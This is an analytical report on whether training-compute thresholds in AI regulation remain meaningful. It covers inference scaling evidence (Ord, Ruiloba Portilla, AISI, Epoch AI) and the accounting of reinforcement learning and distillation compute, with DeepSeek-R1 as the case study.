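OpenAI made the effect of inference compute widely known in September 2024, when it announced o1. It published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. They showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model used on each problem. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis, so continued gains in accuracy required repeatedly multiplying the compute.

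That December, ARC Prize published a chart of o3's results on the first version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview scored between 8% and 13%, versions of o1 scored between 25% and 32%, and o3 scored 76% and 88% at its two budgets. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord took the chart as evidence that OpenAI could increase inference compute 10,000-fold without reaching a plateau. But o1-mini and o3 were trained differently, so the gap between them combines the effects of training and inference compute. The 12-point difference between the two o3 results is a better guide to what the larger budget alone added.

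### The original trade-off study

Most later estimates of the exchange rate between training and inference compute go back to *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which predates reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to published results and to their own experiments with programs that play the board game Hex, looking for combinations of training and inference compute that gave equal performance. They counted a trade as efficient only while saving one order of magnitude of one kind of compute required less than six extra orders of magnitude of the other.

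Two of their cases, both involving DeepMind's AlphaCode, show the importance of checking candidate answers. AlphaCode generated many candidate programs per problem. When it could submit only ten of them, extra inference could replace at most one order of magnitude of training compute, and doing so took about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. With unlimited submissions, extra inference could replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute, which took six orders of magnitude more inference compute. Each order of magnitude of inference then replaced about 0.5 orders of magnitude of training, down from about 0.7.

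In the Hex experiments, the amount of search needed to replace training depended on how well the program played. For weak programs, a little more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra search replaced one order of magnitude of training. Near perfect play, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training, because larger networks alone could not reach that level. At perfect play, search could no longer be traded for training.

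From these cases Villalobos and Atkinson drew estimates for different kinds of task. The exchange rates in the last column follow from their ranges.

| Kind of task | Extra inference, orders of magnitude | Training saved, orders of magnitude | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1 to 2 | About 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps or separable parts | 2 to 3 | About 2 | 0.7 to 1 |
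| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The exchange rates between training and inference compute overlap almost completely across kinds of task. The tasks differ mainly in how much training compute extra inference can replace, from about one order of magnitude to as many as four.

The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the larger figure because they had to extrapolate their AlphaCode curve over twice the range of the data, and because results from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off even with unlimited attempts. For combinations of techniques on tasks whose solutions are not easy to check, they expected savings of two to three orders of magnitude at most, since techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. *Train once, deploy many*, a later publication from Epoch AI,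 where Villalobos and Atkinson both worked, describes the trade-off as holding only within a limited span, "often a few orders of magnitude".

### Ord's rule and the effect of a plateau

Ord used this research for a rule of thumb. In the *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* version, it reads

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

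At this rate, multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP whose users multiply its inference compute by 10,000 (10⁴). The calculation is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. Its effective compute is about 60 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although its training compute is a tenth of that threshold.

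If the model plateaus at 100 times its usual budget, only the first two of the four orders of magnitude count. The result is 24 + 0.7 × 2 = 25.4, equivalent to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is still above the EU threshold but well below California's 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table repeats the calculation for the range of exchange rates in the earlier research, assuming the user spends up to 10,000 times the usual budget.

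| Exchange rate | Plateau at 10 times | Plateau at 100 times | No plateau up to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^24.5 FLOP | 10^25.0 FLOP | 10^26.0 FLOP |
| 0.7 | 10^24.7 FLOP | 10^25.4 FLOP | 10^26.8 FLOP |
| 1.0 | 10^25.0 FLOP | 10^26.0 FLOP | 10^28.0 FLOP |

At an exchange rate of 0.7, moving the plateau from 10 to 10,000 times multiplies the effective compute by about 125. With the plateau at 100 times, doubling the exchange rate from 0.5 to 1.0 multiplies it by only 10. The exchange rate makes a large difference only when the plateau is high.

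The rule also requires a starting budget, which Ord does not specify. GPT-4-style models answered in a few hundred or a thousand tokens, whereas reasoning models may write tens of thousands by default. A reasoning model's default budget therefore already includes part of the possible increase. Adding the full benefit of a larger budget to the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training would count some improvement twice.

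Ord acknowledges in both versions of his paper that a plateau could limit his example, because current techniques often stop improving results. In the first version he adds that a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times the compute, and in the revised version that gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. But he treats this as an engineering problem that AI companies are solving quickly, and cites o3 as an example of their progress.

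### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested the rule against newer models in August 2026, as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance team. He suspected that larger inference budgets would not make training compute irrelevant. He took benchmark scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and matched them to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA diamond, AIME 2025, the expert-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents.

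For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla divided the runs by number of output tokens into eight bands of equal width on a log scale. He averaged the ten best scores in each band and joined the averages into a curve. The curves rose and then flattened or fell. When he also grouped the models by training compute, those with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. When he grouped them by half-year of release, newer models had higher curves, but every curve still showed diminishing returns.

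Ruiloba Portilla took his exchange rate from GPQA diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. However, the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is only about 1.2 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 14.4 = 1.16). An increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude would have required 2.8 million tokens.

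If it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute, the exchange rate in Ord's terms is 1/1.4, or 0.71, almost exactly the 0.7 he assumed. If it takes 1.16, the rate is 0.86, which makes inference somewhat more useful than he assumed. The long-document test gave a rate of about 1, since models in one band of training compute needed ten times as many tokens to match those in the next band up. All these rates fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

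None of these estimates is precise. For the GPQA comparison, Ruiloba Portilla used training-compute bands half an order of magnitude wide. Models from two bands whose lower edges are one order of magnitude apart can therefore differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. With the reported token counts, that range alone would allow an exchange rate between 0.4 and 1.3. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate.

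Measuring inference in tokens instead of FLOP matters less for Ord's rule, because the rule multiplies a single model's own budget. It does matter when comparing the computation that models of different sizes use. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third as much computation per token. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation as the larger model would use.

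Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla argues that a model's training compute limits how much inference can add, and that going further requires more training. He therefore thinks the data weaken Ord's claim that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷, and he concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful. However, his GPQA comparison spans just over one order of magnitude in tokens, while Ord's example requires four.

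### Two models from the same release

Comparing two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids some of the problems of comparing unrelated models. OpenAI released both on the same day, and users can set either to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the smaller about 5.5 × 10²³, a ninth as much. The 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty falls between these two figures.

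Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally biggest on the harder benchmarks.

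This supports his view that training compute limits how much a larger inference budget can help, at least on difficult tasks. He also writes that inference replaces training compute most effectively on such tasks, but the SciCode result suggests the opposite. If extra tokens help the smaller model much less, its users need a very large budget to match the larger model, and may never match it. His method of calculating these gains compares only low and high effort, so it cannot show where either model would plateau.

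### Problems with the evidence for a plateau

Ord's rule counts orders of magnitude, so it already assumes diminishing returns, with each further gain taking ten times as many tokens as the one before. His example fails only if tenfold increases in tokens stop producing gains or produce much smaller ones.

Most of Ruiloba Portilla's curves cannot show that, because they join results from different models. The ten best runs in a low-token band and the ten best in a high-token band may have no model in common. A model may write an unusually large number of tokens because it is inefficient or keeps making mistakes. Its poor score is then little evidence of how a stronger model would do with the same budget. Benchmark scores also have to level off as they approach 100%, even if the extra computation would still help with harder problems.

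Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that he did not examine repeated sampling with a way to filter the results. This method had the largest trade-off between training and inference compute in the 2023 study, and it suits an attacker who can try many times and recognise success. His data also show that the most useful budgets are growing. On every benchmark except the long-document test, the best-scoring model's token use generally rose from one half-year to the next. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

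*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* provides better evidence that plateaus are real. It gave agents more steps on tasks that could all benefit from them, and found that beyond some point, more computation often made the agents unstable and reduced their performance. That point varied with the model and the type of task, so a plateau measured for one model may be a poor estimate for its successor.

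### Fixed models at several budgets

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this more directly by giving the same model different budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks. Each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, or 10 to 1,000 times the benchmark's usual budget. The scaffold used compaction, and the models could submit up to 999 answers to each task.

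The researchers ran every test with and without feedback. With feedback, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. Without feedback, it learned only that the software had saved its answer. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Dividing the budget among separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst where an agent had to build on earlier work in the same computer environment. The feedback results show what a user with a reliable way to check answers can achieve, but they overstate what the same budget would achieve on questions without such a check.

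AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on programming tasks. Performance on mathematics and academic questions improved by about 22%, though the budget for Humanity's Last Exam rose only to 5 million. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model's performance leveled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

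AISI found that gains from larger budgets continued longest in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with the security company Irregular, compares models released before and during November 2025. The newer models gained more from large budgets and could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested budgets of up to 100 million tokens on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

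A few attempts at these budgets are inexpensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive cost less than $60. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, although an evaluator who needs repeated runs on many tasks would spend much more.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 programming tasks from METR. The token count rose roughly in proportion to the human time. The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low token limit therefore makes agents fail the longest tasks first, and these may matter most to a regulator.

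The token limit also affects forecasts based on time horizons. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of cybersecurity task it completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the lower limit. At that pace, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of new model releases. AISI also found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of it.

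These experiments partly support both sides of the disagreement about the plateau. Ord was right that AI companies would find ways to use much larger budgets productively. In Ruiloba Portilla's favor, doing so took new models, and giving old ones more tokens achieved less. But the new models also had different post-training, and AISI's comparisons do not separate its effect from that of a larger training run, so they do not show that training compute alone determines where the plateau lies. Most of the longest gains are also in cybersecurity, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest they may not extend to all programming tasks.

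An evaluator can look for the plateau by measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular proposed the measure. At a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. AISI and Irregular both found this U-shape in tests on difficult tasks. The lowest point gives the most economical budget, but capability may peak at a much larger one, since some tasks can be solved only at a high cost per success.

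### Open mathematics problems with a dollar budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). This makes the check on its answers almost perfect. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

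Epoch AI tested five models at the same budget. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and several agent setups. Astra solved three more problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
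| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ended those attempts before they succeeded. Each of these problems also had at least one failed attempt, so a single run with a larger budget could easily have missed the solution. Problems 74 and 126 were already solvable, and Astra solved them on every attempt.

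The successful attempts cost little compared with the total for all attempts, which was more than $220,000. The benchmark run cost about $20,000. Spending 11 times as much increased the number of solutions from two to five, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none of them. Even with a reliable way to check solutions, more attempts help little when each has almost no chance of success.

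Astra may have had the mathematical ideas for the problems it still failed to solve, since much of a $300 budget could go on translating a proof into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, whose written proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch AI also varied the agent setup and the number of attempts from problem to problem, so these results do not isolate the effect of budget on performance.

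By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The list gives no inference budgets for solutions from outside Epoch AI, so we cannot tell from it whether they came from a better model, a larger budget or both.

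## Counting reinforcement learning and generated training data

Extra inference compute improves only the answer it is used for. A developer can also have a model generate tokens during training and use them to update a model's parameters, which improves every later answer. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on another model's text both do this. The computation belongs in the training-compute figure, but it is easy to miss because much of it consists of running a model and few developers report it. One exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has published enough about its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for outsiders to estimate the compute.

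### The compute of a reinforcement-learning run

Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, with 2N to run the model and 4N to work backwards through the network and calculate how each parameter should change. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N counts only the active parameters.

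A reinforcement-learning run involves both kinds of work. If the model generates G tokens and the program trains it on T tokens, the compute is

C ≈ 2N × G + 6N × T

When the program trains once on everything the model generates, T equals G and the total is 8N FLOP per token. A model with 37 billion active parameters that generates and trains on 10¹¹ tokens therefore uses about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

In that case generation takes a quarter of the compute. Its share rises if the developer discards some of the answers, for example by keeping only the correct ones.

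| Generated tokens used for training | Compute per generated token | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8N | 25% |
| One in 3 | 4N | 50% |
| One in 10 | 2.6N | 77% |
| One in 100 | 2.06N | 97% |

Other parts of the run also resemble ordinary use of a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a system with four modules. The first generates answers. The second runs an older copy of the model over them, to keep the new version from drifting too far, and scores some of them with a separate reward model. The third checks answers by fixed rules, for instance by running code. Only the fourth changes the parameters. Running the older copy adds another 2N FLOP per token, so about 40% of the compute goes to running models without training them, even if no answers are discarded.

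Generation takes up an even larger share of the chips' time. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. To someone monitoring the chips from outside, the training run may therefore look similar to a service answering customers.

### DeepSeek-R1's training compute

DeepSeek built R1 on a pre-trained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took

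6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives the same sum, rounded to 3 × 10²⁴. It also describes the figure as plausible given the number of chips and days DeepSeek reported. The figure would mean the chips ran at about 23% of their rated speed.

DeepSeek published how much time its H800 chips (a version of Nvidia's H100) spent on the later stages. Simon Willison's blog post *DeepSeek v3* gives the total for V3 as 2,788,000 GPU-hours, so the two can be compared.

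| Stage | GPU-hours | Compared with V3's training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a first version | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 itself | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $294,000. It leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older chips.

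Estimating from the number of tokens gives a much smaller share. At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. Epoch AI read an average length of about 4,000 tokens off DeepSeek's charts, rising to about 8,000 by the end of training. Those lengths imply 2 × 10¹⁰ to 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, the run took 6 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% to 0.4% of pre-training. V3's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, perhaps adds another quarter. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, the formula would give only about 2%.

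Both figures can be right if the chips were idle most of the time. At the rated speed that Epoch AI assumed, 101,000 GPU-hours could have supplied about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the run used roughly 1% to 2% of the chips' capacity. The batch schedule suggests why. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192 on 512 chips, or 16 per chip, and completed a batch every 18 minutes on average. For most of the run, an answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, an answer of that length takes 11 minutes. Chips that finished shorter answers probably sat idle until the longest answers in the batch were done.

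An inspector who converted R1-Zero's GPU-hours into FLOP at pre-training efficiency would get about 1.3 × 10²³, 10 to 20 times the estimate from its token count. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP, so the run would break the limit if compute were estimated from GPU-hours but fall far below it if compute were estimated from tokens.

Outside estimates can be off by even more when a developer withholds a single setting. In January 2025, before DeepSeek published its batch size, Epoch AI assumed the values from the company's earlier work, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, and estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of pre-training compute. Epoch AI called this assumption the largest source of uncertainty, and the real batch turned out to be 128 times smaller. Its cost estimate of about $1 million was much closer to the real figure, because the real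 run used hardware inefficiently, which offset most of the difference in computation.

MIRI estimates R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than either count gives. The difference hardly matters for a rule based on total compute. By all the estimates, reinforcement learning added only a little to R1's training compute, so the pre-training figure alone is close to the total.

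### What the reinforcement learning added

An estimate of R1-Zero's capability that left out reinforcement learning would have been badly wrong. During the reinforcement learning run, the share of AIME problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when graded on the most common of several answers. The run used no human demonstrations of how to reason through the problems. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

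The method compares a group of answers to the same question. It converts each answer's reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce the correct ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

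This is why the strength of the pre-trained model still matters. If a model solves a problem on 15% of attempts, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem on only 0.1% of attempts, about 98% of groups will contain none, and nearly all the computation will be wasted. Epoch AI makes the same point and considers getting a good, cheap base model to be most of the difficulty in building something like R1.

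The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same pre-trained base.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA diamond, science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
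| SimpleQA, factual questions | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions on format | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The gains are largest where a program can check the answer. Software repair improved much less. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the smaller gain to slow tests, which slowed training so much that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The comparison understates what the whole technique can add, because V3 had already learned from an earlier model in the R1 series.

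Part of the gain came from longer answers. R1-Zero wrote increasingly long answers throughout training without being told to, and used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, answer length and the score both jumped. This fits Ord's view that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use more inference compute, though a single run cannot show how much of the improvement would remain without the extra compute.

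### How returns and growth affect the indicator

Additional reinforcement learning brings diminishing returns, as OpenAI's chart for o1 suggested. R1-Zero's accuracy on the easier problems in the MATH benchmark reached 90% to 95% early in training and then stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. More compute helps only while the developer still has problems that the model solves only some of the time.

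Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so developers had a lot of room to expand it. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by 10 raises total training compute by only 9%, from 101 to 110. The next factor of 10 raises the total to 200, and another raises it to 1,100, an increase as large as a new generation of pre-training. Going by R1's GPU-hours, reinforcement learning and the related fine-tuning could have grown 19-fold before they took as much chip time as V3's training. A training-compute figure is therefore least informative during the early growth of reinforcement learning and becomes more informative again once this stage is large, provided the figure includes it.

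People outside the companies can't say with much confidence how far the leading models of 2026 have moved in this direction, since they have to estimate even the total training compute of most closed models. DeepSeek's experience with batch sizes suggests that estimates of the reinforcement learning compute could be wrong by a factor of 100.

GPT-5 shows that the indicator can even move the wrong way, since OpenAI trained it with less compute than the less capable GPT-4.5.

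In a hypothetical example, one developer trains a plain model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Another spends 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and adds 20% for reinforcement learning, totaling 3.6 × 10²⁵. If the reinforcement learning has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, roughly Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning models, the second model performs on reasoning tasks like a plain model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It outperforms the first on those tasks with about a third of the compute. A smaller model also needs less compute for reinforcement learning, since each token takes 8N FLOP. With half the active parameters, the same compute covers twice as many tokens.

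The model trained with more compute can regain the lead in capability once both developers use the same post-training. Until then, a regulator who ranks models by training compute may examine the less capable one first. The ranking is most reliable among models whose developers use similar methods, and on tasks that reinforcement learning improves least.

### Counting generated training data

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own fresh answers. Developers also store generated text and train other models on it, so the compute count must include both generating the text and training on it. For each token the developer keeps, generation takes 2N FLOP divided by the share of generated text kept, where N is the generating model's parameter count. Training then takes 6N FLOP per token on each pass through the data, with N now the new model's parameter count.

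DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1 contained about 800,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems. An earlier version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. Training on the whole set two or three times took 2 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used for pre-training. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens took another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or ten times that if DeepSeek kept one answer in ten.

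The amounts of compute are larger for pre-training data. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* by Ord suggests that developers could use a model to judge every collected document and discard the worst. If the judge is as large as the model they intend to train, reading the documents takes 2N FLOP per token and training on them takes 6N, so the filter adds a third to the compute of the run. Ord also suggests generating proofs and programs until some pass a check, or writing essays, editing them several times and keeping only the best. If a developer generates 100 tokens for each one it keeps, generation takes 200N FLOP per token kept, more than 30 times the compute for training on that token once.

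Some of the relevant computation may have happened at another company. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's pre-training data, which came from ordinary web pages and e-books, included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately, but V3 may have learned from them. OpenAI paid for the compute that produced those answers, and no reasonable counting method would add it to V3's total.

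Better data also changes how much capability a given FLOP count indicates. Scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, as MIRI points out in its explanation of the proposed thresholds. If a developer replaces average web text with carefully selected solutions, a run of the same size will produce a more capable model than the old curve predicts. Adding the compute used to generate the data makes the total accurate, but the curve still assumes the old data quality.

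### AlphaGo Zero

Generated data could have a much larger effect if a developer used each improved model to write better data for the next. The developer would first run a model with far more inference compute than usual so that it performs above its normal level, a step called amplification. The developer would then train a successor on this output to reach similar results with less compute, which is called distillation. The same two steps could be repeated with each successor for as long as they bring improvements.

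The standard example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind repeatedly trained the program's network to predict the results of the program's own search. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind also used the outcomes to train the network to predict the winner.

After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. Training continued for 40 days and 29 million games, or more than 1,000 rounds of 25,000 games each. By then the network could no longer get better at predicting what the search would choose.

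At the end of training, the full program had a rating of 5,185 and the network alone 3,055, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, so the best play still depended on a large amount of inference compute.

### Ord's argument for language models

Ord asks whether the same cycle could work for a language model. A developer would start with a model such as GPT-4o and amplify it by letting it reason at length, as o1 does. The developer would then train a successor to give the final answers without the reasoning, which would make it more capable than GPT-4o with the same compute per answer. If the successor were also given time to reason, it might solve problems that were too hard for the amplified GPT-4o, and the developer would train the next successor on those solutions.

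If each round worked, capability could keep rising without a larger pre-training run. Ord thinks the rounds might also follow each other much faster than new generations of pre-trained models do. A complete total of training compute would include the rounds, but the increase could be modest. Ten rounds that each used as much compute as all the work DeepSeek did to turn V3-Base into R1 would take 1.47 million GPU-hours, adding about 50% to the compute used to train V3. A regulator who saw that increase might have no reason to expect more than a slightly better model.

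Ord separately considers a less worrying case, in which a developer who has run out of good text uses generated data to fill a larger pre-training run. The FLOP figure would then rise along with capability, so training compute would remain about as good an indicator as before.

### Amplification and distillation in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek went through part of this cycle when it turned R1-Zero into R1. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them, and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of V3-Base. After reinforcement learning, that model generated most of the 800,000 samples described above. DeepSeek then fine-tuned another fresh copy of V3-Base on those samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

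The scores of the intermediate versions suggest that distillation worked very well. The model trained only on the 800,000 samples scored 78.1% on AIME, the same as R1-Zero after 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Training on the samples took at most about half as much computation as the R1-Zero run and didn't require the slow generation of reinforcement learning. Once a developer has found good reasoning through reinforcement learning, it can train another model to reproduce it with relatively little computation.

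The evidence for further amplification is mixed. The final round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by less than 2 points, to 79.8%, and the Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. On GPQA diamond, R1 scored about 4 points below R1-Zero. DeepSeek says the gains in mathematics and programming were small because most of the reasoning training had happened in earlier stages. Two rounds with human editing in between are too few to tell whether scores would keep rising over a longer series, and DeepSeek designed the second round mainly to make R1 pleasant to use.

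DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and two from Meta's Llama family (8 and 70 billion). It used no reinforcement learning on them, yet reports that they reasoned better than the versions their original developers had tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. An outsider who saw only that number would have little idea of what the model had gained, because the compute-intensive work of discovering how to reason took place in R1's training.

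Unlike the successors in Ord's argument, these models still need a lot of inference compute, because they learned to write out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 comes closer to what Ord had in mind. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distillation from R1, and in a passage that Willison quotes, DeepSeek says that it transferred reasoning ability from the R1 series while controlling the length of V3's answers. V3 therefore gained some of a reasoning model's skill while remaining an ordinary chat model. DeepSeek also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1, and all the versions started from the same pre-training run.

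### Ruiloba Portilla's evidence

In his analysis for MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that the wider industry is moving towards such a cycle. He could not observe one directly, so he examined whether the conditions for it exist, above all whether good reasoning can be generated cheaply.

One sign is the size of models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out how to divide a given amount of training compute between parameters and data, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they used to test it. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers increasingly use fewer parameters and more data than the rule recommends. The ratio of actual to recommended model size fell by about 42% per year, halving roughly every 15 months. A smaller model takes less compute to run for each token, so the same chips can generate more training data.

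He also calculated how fast the cost of reaching a given score is falling. For several levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, he took the cheapest model that had reached that level by each date and multiplied its price per token by the number of tokens it used. The median decline was a factor of 73 per year. Epoch AI found a similar median of 50, with a range from 9 to 900 depending on the benchmark.

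The rate is very uncertain. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the trends with the smallest statistical errors, the factor became 32,000. Most of that came from one level of the index, where the starting point was the expensive o1. Without that level, the weighted factor was 27.

Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to computation. Epoch AI noted that R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, though the two performed about equally well. It thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's larger profit margin. A company that generates training data with its own model pays only what the model costs to run, so its costs may fall much less over time than market prices do.

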